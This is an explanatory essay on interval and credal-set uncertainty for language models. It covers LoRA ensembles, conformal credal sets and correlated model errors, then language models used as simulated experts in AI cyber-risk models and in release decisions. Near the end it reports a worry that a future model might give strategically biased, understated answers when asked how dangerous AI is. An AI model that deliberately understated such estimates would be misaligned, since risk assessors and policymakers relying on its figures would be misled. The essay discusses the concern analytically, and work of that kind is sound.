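In the Diwali example, all the written answers fell into one group. The adapters gave that group total probabilities from 0.776 to 0.872, leaving at most 0.224 for unwritten answers. The interval was therefore [0.776, 1], and the system committed to the right answer.

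A user can also set the penalty κ for a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1 and abstaining scores 0, the worst-case expected score for answering is *L* − κ(1 − *L*), where *L* is the lower probability that the answer is right. Under Γ-maximin, the model should therefore answer when *L* is at least κ/(1 + κ). On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, Llama answered 54% of questions with 93% accuracy when κ was 0.5, and 16% with no errors when κ was 4.

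### Results on the benchmarks

The next table compares methods on Gemma. Each method ranks the questions by its confidence score, and the figures are the percentage of correct answers among the top 80%. Semantic entropy samples 16 answers from one model and measures how much their meanings vary. Bayesian-LoRA makes random changes to the weights of a single adapter.

| Benchmark | Single model | Semantic entropy | Bayesian-LoRA | Five adapters, averaged | Five adapters, credal set |
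|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 79.5 | 77.5 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 71.0 | 72.5 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 73.5 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 97.3 | 91.7 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 94.3 | 87.5 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 95.3 |

Having five adapters clearly helps, but treating them as a credal set improves very little on averaging them. The last two columns differ by only one or two questions in every row, out of 200 answered questions in the first three rows and 400 in the last two. For the other models, the gaps were larger and neither method was consistently better. The credal set did better by 8 points for Llama on ARC-Challenge and for Qwen on CoQA, but worse by 4.5 points for Qwen on TriviaQA with a passage. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that most of the detection comes from the ensemble and that the credal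 set's contribution is a decision about when to answer.

That decision worked well on most of the benchmarks. Across the three models, the system committed on 73–91% of multiple-choice questions and 31–48% of CoQA questions. Those answers were right 90.5–98.4% of the time on multiple choice and 91–96% on CoQA. When the researchers corrupted the CoQA passages, the system, without any adjustment, committed on only 4–8% of questions, and 22–33% of those answers were right.

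The TriviaQA results show that wide intervals can have little to do with ignorance. Gemma committed to an answer on 45.6% of questions without a passage to read but on only 1.2% with one, even though the accuracy of its best answer rose from 76% to 83% with the passage. The adapters formatted their answers differently, and on average about 78% of the probability was on answers that the search never listed.

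The researchers also grouped multiple-choice questions by the midpoint of the chosen answer's interval and compared each group's accuracy with its average interval. Accuracy was inside the interval in 24 of 30 groups, though many of these intervals were wide enough to make that easy. Most questions were in the most confident group for their model and benchmark, where the intervals were only 0.02 to 0.04 wide. In four of those six groups, accuracy was one or two points below the interval.

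### Repeated stories and the temperature setting

Running one model many times also produces a spread. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann, 2025) used 500 writing prompts from Reddit, each with ten stories by people. Four models wrote ten stories for each prompt under each of five sampling settings, 100,000 stories in all. For every set of ten, the researchers measured how much pairs of stories differed in meaning, vocabulary and grammar. The stories by people averaged 0.645 for meaning, 0.328 for vocabulary and 0.315 for grammar.

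Each prompt thus becomes a point with three coordinates. The researchers call the smallest convex shape that contains all 500 points a credal set. But the points are measures of variety, not probability distributions, so the shape gives no lower or upper probabilities.

The best match between a model's shape and the human one scored 0.434 out of 1. The overlap between the shapes never exceeded 0.033, and Garces Arias and colleagues conclude that models and people occupy largely separate regions. Their overlap measure can't show this, because it only counts corners of one shape that lie near a corner of the other. A square rotated 45 degrees about its centre still covers 83% of its original area, but its corners are far from the original ones. The paper also defines the match score as the overlap but reports different numbers for the two, so it is unclear what 0.434 means.

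The results for *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, are more useful here. The table shows how closely model output matches human variety at two temperatures.

| Model | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.434 | 0.212 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.333 | 0.188 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.309 | 0.399 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.196 | 0.409 |

Differences between sampling settings accounted for 39.4% to 72.0% of the total variance, depending on the model. Garces Arias and colleagues label this part "epistemic", which usually means uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, but changing the temperature does not change a model's knowledge. The same problem affects probability ranges collected over repeated runs, as in one of the prompts that Yang and colleagues tested. At a temperature near zero, the runs would be almost identical and the range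 almost a point, so such a range means little unless the temperature is reported.

### Reading quantiles from activations

Sampling is also slow. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, avoided most of it by using a *probe*, a small network that predicts something about a model from its internal activations. They gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers to continue, and the probe took the activations of the last eight layers before the model wrote any digits. For each of seven quantiles, from the 2.5th percentile to the 97.5th, it predicted an order of magnitude and then a value at that scale. The researchers trained the probe with the pinball loss on 100 sampled answers per series.

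On artificial data, the probe's 90% ranges contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the model's sampled answers. They did less well on real series such as birth and airline passenger counts:

| Training data for the probe | Share of samples inside the 90% range |
|---|---|
| Other series from the same real datasets | 88.5% |
| Different real datasets | 82.1% |
| Artificial data only | 67.7% |

The probe's estimate of the next number was also about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 samples. The activations therefore contain much information about how spread out the model's answers will be.

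These coverage figures compare the probe with the model's own answers, not with the numbers that came next in the series. If the model is overconfident, a perfect probe will reproduce the overconfidence. Piskorz and colleagues recover one distribution, not a credal set, so the probe's ranges are quantity intervals.

### Credal sets with a coverage guarantee

None of these methods guarantees that the true distribution lies inside the set. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier provide one that does in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*. They take the conformal method that others use to correct ranges for quantities and apply it to whole distributions. Their method needs examples whose labels are distributions. Their real dataset, ChaosNLI, has 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the shares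 of the three answers form the label.

1. Train a model to predict these shares on some of the pairs.
2. For 500 other pairs, measure the distance between the predicted shares and the actual ones.
3. For a 90% target, sort the distances and take the 451st smallest.
4. For a new pair, include every distribution within that distance of the prediction.

The set then has at least a 90% probability of containing the annotators' shares, however poor the model is, as long as the new pair comes from the same source as the old ones. Over ten random splits of the data, average coverage met or exceeded the target.

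The guarantee doesn't show which predictions are based on little evidence. With the simplest distance, every set has the same radius, whether or not the model has learned anything about the subject. For a yes-or-no question and a radius of 0.15, a prediction of 0.5 becomes [0.35, 0.65] and 0.7 becomes [0.55, 0.85]. One of the five versions that Javanmardi and colleagues tested lets the size vary by having the model predict a second-order distribution for each pair.

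The larger obstacle for forecasting is that the labels are outcomes rather than true probabilities. Suppose a model gives every event a probability of 0.7, and 70% of the events happen. The distance between forecast and label is 0.3 for events that happen and 0.7 for the rest. Covering 90% of the labels requires a radius of 0.7, so the interval is [0, 1] even though 0.7 was exactly right. In simulations by Javanmardi and colleagues, the sets almost always reached their target coverage of the true distribution even with one observed label per example, but they were larger than with more labels. The formal guarantee for the true distribution requires a known limit on label noise.

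Later work relaxes or extends parts of this method. Caprio, Stutz and Li (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, build similar regions for data whose correct labels are uncertain. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) derives a calibrated set of possible answers from an ensemble's credal set, without assuming that the credal set contains the truth. The software library *probly* (2026) includes conformal credal sets and checks them against distributions of human labels.

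*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) builds its set of probabilities from every model that explains the training data nearly as well as the best one. It does not interpret the set's size as a measure of ignorance, which seems wise. Training enough models for this takes a lot of compute, and the trained models tend to cluster close to the best one, so Hofman and colleagues developed a method that needs less compute and suits large models.

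### What disagreement measures

Two models can agree because both have learned the answer or because both lack the same information. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with an example that can be restated using two coins. All the training data are tosses of a fair coin, and the question is whether another coin, which has either two heads or two tails, will land heads. Models that have learned the best available forecast all give 50%, so their range is [0.5, 0.5], the same as for the fair coin. One toss of the other coin would show which kind it is, but no number of tosses of the fair coin would.

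Young also considers the opposite extreme, in which networks fit one fixed dataset perfectly. Their disagreement then depends on their random initial weights, and doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the variance of their predictions. Real ensembles fall between the two cases.

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen models on rough estimation questions and found that the errors of two models correlated at 0.827 on average, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme answers. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. Averaging fifteen models with independent biases would have cut the bias by a factor of 3.87. In two of the four comparisons, averaging did not cut the bias at all, and the largest reduction was a factor of 1.65.

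*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. This figure probably overstates the models' shared ignorance, because every model's error on a question is calculated from the same outcome. For example, forecasters who gave 50% for every toss of the same fair coin would have perfectly correlated errors without having made a mistake.

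Multiple-choice tests avoid that problem, since models can choose different wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

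A credal set does not have to follow the majority of models. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so a set that kept every model's answer would nearly always include the right one. But adding models can only make a set larger. In the LoRA experiments, the share of CoQA questions on which Llama committed to a first token fell from 39% with two adapters to 27% with five. The semantic sets contained the right answer on 84% of questions with two adapters, 90% with four and 89% with five, so adding the fifth adapter did not improve coverage.

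If each member of an ensemble is itself an average over many models, the disagreement between members approaches zero as the number of models in each average grows. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) proves this and suggests that large networks may behave like such averages. The widths of ranges from ensembles that differ in size or construction therefore aren't comparable.

The best reply to these objections is to accept that disagreement between models misses part of their ignorance, and try to measure how much. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides the gap between a model's average loss and the lowest possible loss into two parts. The *visible* part is the improvement from pooling several models' predictions, which is zero if they all agree. The *invisible* part is the gap that remains after pooling, including the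 errors the models share.

Both parts shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster. For pairs of Qwen models, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the visible part by 24% and the invisible part by 47%. If disagreement captured 20% of the gap at the smaller size, it would capture about 26% at the larger one. These estimates depend on a guess at the lowest possible loss, and they are for predicting the next token of ordinary text, not for forecasting. More accurate models could still share more of their wrong answers, because the visible part includes every difference between predicted probabilities, even on questions that the models get right.

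Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that models that share more of their training disagree less. This is a problem for LoRA ensembles, because adapters on one model share all of its original training, so the range of their probabilities mostly reflects choices made in the final stage of training. Manchingal and colleagues accept that no rule based on the ensemble can detect an error that every adapter makes. Separately trained models should give a more informative range, although results on the estimation and law questions suggest that even they share many errors.

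## Language models as estimators in AI risk models

People who model AI risks need many numbers that nobody has measured, such as how many more ransomware attacks would succeed if criminals had a better language model. Some modellers now ask language models for these numbers and the lowest and highest plausible values for each. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from cybercrime, where researchers have compared simulated experts with human ones.

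### How a risk model turns estimates into a total

A quantitative risk model describes one scenario, such as one type of criminal group attacking one type of business, and splits it into factors. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, uses four factors in its cyber models: the number of groups, the attempts each group makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. It then splits the probability of success into probabilities for the steps of an attack, all of which must succeed.

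Suppose 50 groups make 20 attempts each per year, and each success causes $200,000 of damage. An attempt has to pass three steps, and the probabilities of passing them are 50%, 40% and 25%. These multiply to 5%, so 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed and the annual damage is $10 million. If AI raises the three probabilities to 60%, 45% and 30%, the product is 8.1% and the annual damage is $16.2 million, with the same number of groups and attempts. Risk modellers call the increase *uplift*.

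SaferAI converts the best guess and range for each factor into a probability distribution. It then draws one value for each factor, multiplies the values and repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The result is a distribution over the expected annual damage.

A success probability in an AI risk model is the long-run share of attempts that would get past a step. A range for it is therefore a quantity interval, like a range for election turnout. Someone who counted every attempt could score the range, but attackers rarely publicise their failures, and many of these probabilities concern AI systems that do not exist yet.

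### A pilot with human experts

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts could turn benchmark results into estimates for a risk model. It used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The experts saw five of the puzzles in order of difficulty. For each, they assumed it was the hardest a language model could solve, and estimated the probability that a cybercrime group with access to that model would succeed in creating malware. Professional forecasters had put the probability without AI at 25%.

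The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle to make an estimate, discuss it and revise it. Seven finished the workshop, but two had misunderstood the question, which left five answers for each of the three hardest puzzles. The table shows each group's average final estimate.

| Fastest human solution | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28.3% | 27.0% |
| 42 minutes | 41.5% | 27.7% |
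| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58.3% | 33.0% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 71.7% | 38.0% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the language models of the time raised the probability to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest Cybench puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. But the five final answers for the hardest puzzle in the study were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, all outside that range. Their average, 58%, is far from all five answers.

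The experts gave single probabilities, so the range of 40–65% reflects disagreement among them and does not show how unsure any one of them was. The range also cannot be scored against an outcome, because it concerns a hypothetical language model used by a hypothetical group.

The groups disagreed about what the puzzles measure, and more Cybench results would not settle the disagreement. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that could solve hard puzzles. Group B thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, so solving isolated puzzles would add little.

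Some of the disagreement probably developed during the workshop. The groups gave almost the same final answers for the first puzzle, after one member of Group B had dropped from 75% to 30% during the discussion. By the last puzzle, answers within each group differed by at most five points, but the group averages differed by 34 points. Some participants also said they felt pulled to raise their estimate with each new puzzle.

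Larger human studies ask similar conditional questions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities. An ordinary score would apply because these forecasts are precise, but it would take a very long time to be informative. If language models gained those abilities, about 91 years without such an epidemic would favour 0.3% over 1.5% by only three to one.

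### Asking a language model instead

Human experts can need up to a month of part-time work to provide the estimates for one risk model, according to Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. SaferAI asks each expert for four numbers per estimate: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence (from 50% to 100%) that the range contains the true value.

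To get the same numbers from a language model, SaferAI uses two prompts:

1. The model analyses a benchmark task. It lists the steps and skills the task requires, what else an AI that could solve it could probably do, and what would still be too hard for that AI.
2. The model receives this analysis together with descriptions of the attacker, the target and one step of the attack, including the step's success rate without AI. It works out a minimum and a maximum plausible success rate, weighs the arguments and checks its estimate against the rate without AI. It then gives a final probability, a minimum, a maximum and its confidence in the range.

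The instructions tell the model that it has been overconfident in the past and should not favour round numbers. They also require any credible interval to be a 90% interval, but the second prompt asks for a "plausible" range and lets the model state its own confidence. It is unclear which instruction a model would follow.

The model answers as five different cybersecurity experts, such as someone who tests companies' defences by simulating attacks. Another language model wrote most of the detail in these profiles. Each simulated expert answers once, at a temperature of 1.0, and SaferAI averages the five answers. With only one answer per profile, no one can tell whether two answers differ because of the profiles or because of random sampling. The spread of the five answers is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty, and it cannot be scored as a forecast.

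The range from each simulated expert is more meaningful. If the stated confidence is 80%, the two ends are most naturally read as the 10th and 90th percentiles of one distribution. The interval score could reward an honest range if someone measured the true rate, but only if the organiser set the confidence level. For any given range, stating a higher confidence only increases the penalty for a miss, so an expert who could choose the level would state 50%, the lowest SaferAI allows, to score well. SaferAI lets experts choose because studies of expert judgement suggest that this reduces overconfidence, which is a sensible reason as long as experts aren't paid by score.

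Murray and colleagues also considered credal networks, which would keep the estimates as sets of probabilities throughout the calculation. They chose ordinary distributions instead, partly because credal networks can take a lot of computation.

SaferAI ran several checks on the estimator before using it widely. The estimates generally rose with the difficulty of the benchmark task and changed sensibly when the attacker or the defences became stronger. When the researchers described the same AI systems by their results on two different benchmarks, the estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. These checks could expose incoherent estimates, but an estimator could pass them all and still get every rate wrong.

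### Simulated and human experts on the same scenario

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the methodology to nine types of cyberattack. Human experts estimated the uplift for only one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, for ten factors at five levels of AI capability. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Five simulated experts, all run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated the same factors.

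| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | Simulated experts were within 6% of the human estimates on average, and never more than 15% away |
| Quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage | Simulated experts were often lower, by up to 70% |
| Disagreement within the panel | Smaller among the simulated experts |
| Total risk | Human estimates of the increase were much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten |
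| Harder benchmark tasks | Total risk always rose in the human estimates, but sometimes fell in the simulated ones |

The totals can still differ widely even though the probabilities match closely. If six probabilities are each 6% too low, their product is 31% too low. But if the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage are each 54% too low, the total is too low by a factor of ten. Quantities also leave more room for disagreement because they have no upper limit, and the human experts disagreed far more about them than about probabilities.

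Murray and colleagues also tested whether the experts' ranges were consistent with their disagreements. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's average has some reason to be less sure and give a wider range. For each expert, the researchers calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average. The human experts' correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, and the simulated experts were less consistent on average. This test doesn't use outcomes, so it can't show whether the ranges contain the truth. It would also penalise an expert who disagreed with everyone for good reason.

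The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, which seems inconsistent with the prompt's statement that the hypothetical AI can also do all the easier tasks. This may be partly because the language model received one task at a time, while the human experts saw all the tasks together and could easily keep their answers in order. SaferAI's ranking of the tasks may also be wrong in places. Human experts made odd mistakes too. One, apparently without noticing, gave an estimate three times lower than the figure without AI.

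### How narrow ranges lower the total

Models often give ranges for unknown quantities that are too narrow, and in SaferAI's calculation this also lowers the central estimate. For each quantity, SaferAI fits a distribution with a lower limit *a*, a most likely value *m* and an upper limit *b*, whose mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. Suppose a human and a simulated expert agree that the most likely number of criminal groups is 20. If the human's limits are 10 and 150, the mean is 40. If the simulated expert's limits are 15 and 30, the mean is about 21. If the means differ by the same ratio for three quantities that the risk model multiplies together, the simulated expert's product is lower by a factor of about seven, even though their best guesses are identical.

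This probably contributed to a strange result in the cyber study. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, giving attackers the best AI of the time appeared to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave wide, lopsided ranges for attacks without AI and much narrower, more symmetric ones for attacks with it, which lowered the means for a reason unrelated to what AI does for attackers.

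Narrow ranges also hide the worst cases. The human experts' distribution of total risk became more heavy-tailed as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen such systems in use. Its mean was above the 75th percentile, so a small share of very bad cases accounted for much of the expected damage. The simulated experts' distribution showed no such trend, and its tails were lightest for the AI that existed at the time. Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact totals for decisions.

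One cybersecurity expert reviewed all the simulated estimates for implausible values. An earlier SaferAI experiment gives some idea of how well such a review catches errors. The researchers altered three of twelve probabilities in a risk model, along with the reasons given for them, and told a reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three. In one case, SaferAI had raised its own best guess from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer called the figures "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. A reviewer who starts from a wrong number may correct only part of the error, especially without a warning.

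### Panels that discuss their estimates

SaferAI's simulated experts never see one another's answers. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) adds a discussion by simulating the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons and then revise their estimates. A human Delphi study usually takes three to four months. In the simulated version, one language model plays five experts and also writes the summary.

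Nobody can observe most of the quantities in a risk model, so Lorenz and Fritz judge their panels indirectly. They hold that a reliable estimator must be accurate on similar questions with known answers and must improve its estimates when it receives relevant evidence. They treat agreement with human experts and good written reasoning as further support, but not as requirements.

For the accuracy test, they hid one AI system's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' results, in a single round without discussion. The table shows the results for the two leading models tested, both released in 2025. The last column shows the error from guessing the average of the other systems' success rates.

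| Benchmark | Correlation with the true rates | Average error, in points | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.95–0.97 | 5.7–6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97–0.98 | 4.5–4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91–0.93 | 4.9–5.6 | 16.7 |

When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, the correlations fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Guessing the average of the other systems produces a negative correlation because hiding a strong system lowers that average. Most of the improvement came from restoring the systems' names, so the panels were using information about particular AI systems. That is a real skill, but very different from estimating how many criminals would take up a new tool. On CyberGym, the largest calibration error occurred when the hidden system was better than every system shown to the panel, a case that risk models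 often need to cover.

The simulated experts also gave a plausible range for each success rate. These are quantity intervals with known answers, so they are the easiest ranges in this area of research to check. They contained the true rate in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz say that the ranges are not calibrated confidence intervals, and without a set confidence level, there is no target coverage and the interval score cannot be applied. Still, at the low end, the ranges missed the true rate more often than they contained it, which makes them a poor guide to what is plausible.

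### Which experts the panels agree with

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the malware pilot with simulated panels. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human groups differed by 16.6 points. Agreement with human experts is therefore a weak test, because very different estimates can each be close to some group. SaferAI had found that its own estimator was closer to the more conservative human experts, while GPT-5.1 was close to the less conservative group.

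On the ransomware scenario, the panels again followed the human estimates well for probabilities and less well for counts, such as the number of groups. But Claude Opus 4.1 estimated more uplift than the human experts at high levels of AI capability, whereas SaferAI's simulated experts had estimated less. Raising all simulated estimates of quantities by a fixed amount therefore wouldn't correct them.

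Some of the disagreement came from an unclear question. The experts had to estimate the size of a ransom payment, and the briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified that they meant the amount paid by victims who pay, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of capability. The $165,000 starting point is 70% below the correct $550,000, which matches the largest gap that Murray and colleagues report for quantities, so the same misreading may account for part of that gap.

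Lorenz and Fritz then turned to a 2019 study in which 22 experts each gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, the human median was 120 mm, while the medians from the two simulated panels were about 65 mm, even though the original study could have been in both models' training data. For 2300, the two panels' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. The percentiles for 2050 are proper quantity intervals, and anyone can score them in 2050 if warming has roughly followed one of the paths the experts assumed.

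Disagreement within a panel is a poor measure of its uncertainty. In the ransomware study, different simulated experts run on the same language model differed by 2.4 points per task in their first estimates and by 0.5 after discussion. The same simulated expert run on two different language models differed by 4.8 points before discussion and still by 4.4 after it. In the malware study, replacing the five profiles with five identical ones changed the average estimates by only two or three points. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round answers and by the gap between different models. This is sensible, although even separately trained models share many errors.

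### Whether to use simulated experts

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to assess risks from advanced AI. Several of its authors, including Murray, work at SaferAI.

The main argument for simulated experts is that human experts are scarce. Estimating how AI affects cybercrime or biological weapons requires someone who understands both AI and the threat, and few people do. Their time is expensive, and a risk model can need hundreds of estimates. Simulated panels can also redo their estimates whenever new information arrives. After Lorenz and Fritz added newer observations to the sea-level briefing, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. Reconvening the original experts for such an update would have taken months.

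The participants worried most about the lack of validation. Jackson and colleagues accept that simulated experts can give coherent and plausible estimates, but say nobody has shown that they are accurate in absolute terms. They add that a model's answers depend on its training data and tend to favour well-documented situations, which by definition exclude unprecedented attacks.

They also warn of circularity, because a language model would be helping to judge how dangerous language models are. A future model that recognised such a question might give a biased, perhaps even strategic, answer. None of the comparisons so far is good evidence of such bias. SaferAI's simulated experts gave low estimates, but narrow ranges and unclear questions could explain much of that, and Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the human experts. Still, deliberate understatement would be hard to tell from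 ordinary caution, since there are no true values to compare the estimates with.

Policymakers may also distrust a machine's estimate even if it is as good as a person's. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest combining simulated estimates with human oversight. They also prioritize comparing language models over comparing prompts, which fits Lorenz and Fritz's finding that the choice of model matters more than the choice of expert profile.

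Insurers can check a flood risk model against records of past floods, but AI risk models can't be checked this way because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. A partial substitute is to vary each input and see how much the overall risk estimate changes. This shows which inputs affect the result most, but not whether any of them is accurate.

Controlled trials are a better option. In an uplift study, some participants attempt a task with AI and others without it, and researchers measure the difference. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before such studies report their results. If simulated and human experts all gave 90% ranges for the measured difference in advance, the interval score could compare them fairly and reward honest ranges. However, these trials can only test existing AI systems, and researchers cannot recruit a hostile state's hackers as participants.

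## From probability intervals to decisions about AI risk

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a language model and worries that a hostile group could use it to cause a disaster in the following year. The group would have to try to use the model for an attack, get past the model's safeguards, and carry out the attack. A forecaster estimates that the probability of an attempt is between 0.2 and 0.5. If the group tries, the forecaster gives it a probability between 0.1 and 0.4 of getting past the safeguards, and if it does, a probability between 0.3 and 0.6 of carrying out the attack.

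Human or simulated experts could supply such numbers. These are probability intervals, not quantity intervals, because they concern a single release rather than a long-run success rate like those in SaferAI's cyber models. Splitting a disaster into steps is an old technique. Jackson and colleagues trace its first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

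### Multiplying the intervals

The lower ends multiply to 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006, and the upper ends to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12. The probability of the disaster is therefore between 0.6% and 12%. The upper end of this range is twenty times the lower end, although no single step has an upper end more than four times its lower end. The midpoints multiply to 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.45, or about 0.039.

These bounds are right only if the three probabilities can vary separately. Suppose the intervals came from two experts, each with precise forecasts:

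| Expert | Attempt | Gets past safeguards | Attack succeeds | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.024 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.030 |

The lowest and highest figures for each step match the forecaster's intervals, but the two experts nearly agree on the probability of disaster. The interval [0.006, 0.12] comes from combinations of step probabilities that neither expert believes. A modeller who has the whole credal set should therefore multiply the step probabilities within each distribution first, then take the lowest and highest results.

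Risk modellers more often place a distribution over each range and simulate. If every value in a range is equally likely and the three draws are independent, 90% of the simulated products lie between about 0.015 and 0.076, only about a fivefold difference. This range is narrower partly because it leaves out the most extreme 10% of results, but mostly because a high draw for one step usually comes with lower draws for the others.

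The forecast did not include an assumption that the draws were independent. If the attacker's skill affects every step, all three probabilities might be high together or low together. When the draws rise and fall together, the 90% range is about 0.008 to 0.109, and the average rises from 0.039 to 0.047. Jackson and colleagues note that some cyber risk models treat their factors as independent or only weakly related. Bayesian networks can represent the connections, but they require many more numbers, which experts find hard to estimate well.

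Simulation is the right method for someone who holds a distribution over each range. Otherwise, the narrower result comes from the modeller's assumptions, not from extra evidence about attackers.

### A release threshold of 5%

Suppose the developer values the release at 1 and counts the disaster as a loss of 20. If the disaster has probability *p*, releasing is worth 1 − 20*p* and withholding is worth 0, so releasing is better when *p* is below 0.05.

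| Rule | Probability used | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the midpoints of the three steps | 0.039 | Release |
| Take the midpoint of the final interval | 0.063 | Withhold |
| Worst case (Γ-maximin) | 0.12 | Withhold |
| Best case | 0.006 | Release |
| E-admissibility | Anything from 0.006 to 0.12 | Either |

Even "use the midpoint" is ambiguous, because the two ways of following it lead to opposite decisions. Under the Hurwicz rule, the developer should withhold the model if the worst case gets more than about 39% of the weight.

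A developer should choose the rule before seeing the forecast, so that it can't pick whichever rule gives the answer it wants. But a forecaster who knows the rule can aim for a particular decision. Under the worst-case rule, a forecaster who favors release can lower the upper probability of getting past the safeguards from 0.4 to 0.16, which brings the total down to 0.048, and the model passes. A forecaster who opposes release can block it by keeping the intervals wide. A single score would not reliably discourage either strategy, because no single score is strictly proper for intervals.

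### Wide intervals and missing evidence

A critic could object that an interval of 0.6% to 12% does not settle whether the developer should release the model, because the most permissive rule in the table allows either choice. A precise forecast of 3.9% would at least have led to a decision.

Defenders of intervals can reply that the precise forecast would have hidden how much the decision depends on weak evidence, and that the intervals show where to look for more. All three intervals are 0.3 wide, so their widths don't show which step matters most. It is more useful to ask what would happen if the developer learned one of the probabilities exactly:

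- **Attempt.** The total would be below 5% for certain only if the probability of an attempt were below about 0.208, and the interval starts at 0.2.
- **Safeguards.** A probability below about 0.167 would be enough, and the interval starts at 0.1.
- **Success of the attack.** No value in the interval would be enough.

The developer should therefore test the safeguards first. If testing narrowed the interval for attackers getting past them to [0.1, 0.15], the upper end of the total would fall to 0.045 and every rule in the table would favour release. No single step could settle the question against release. Even if the probability of getting past the safeguards were known to be 0.4, the total could be as low as 0.024.

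This reply works when the developer can collect the evidence in time. Until then, the developer must still either release or withhold the model, and withholding it while waiting amounts to following the worst-case rule. The reply also fails if one step can't be investigated. If any step has the vacuous interval [0, 1], the lower bound on the total risk is zero, and no evidence about the other steps can show that the risk is above 5%.

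### A range for a model's reliability

Some of the missing evidence can come from tests of the model. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces HIP-LLM, a method that turns test results into bounds on a model's reliability. The method assesses the language model rather than using it as a forecaster. The paper defines reliability as the probability that the model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure, given the mix of tasks that users actually send.

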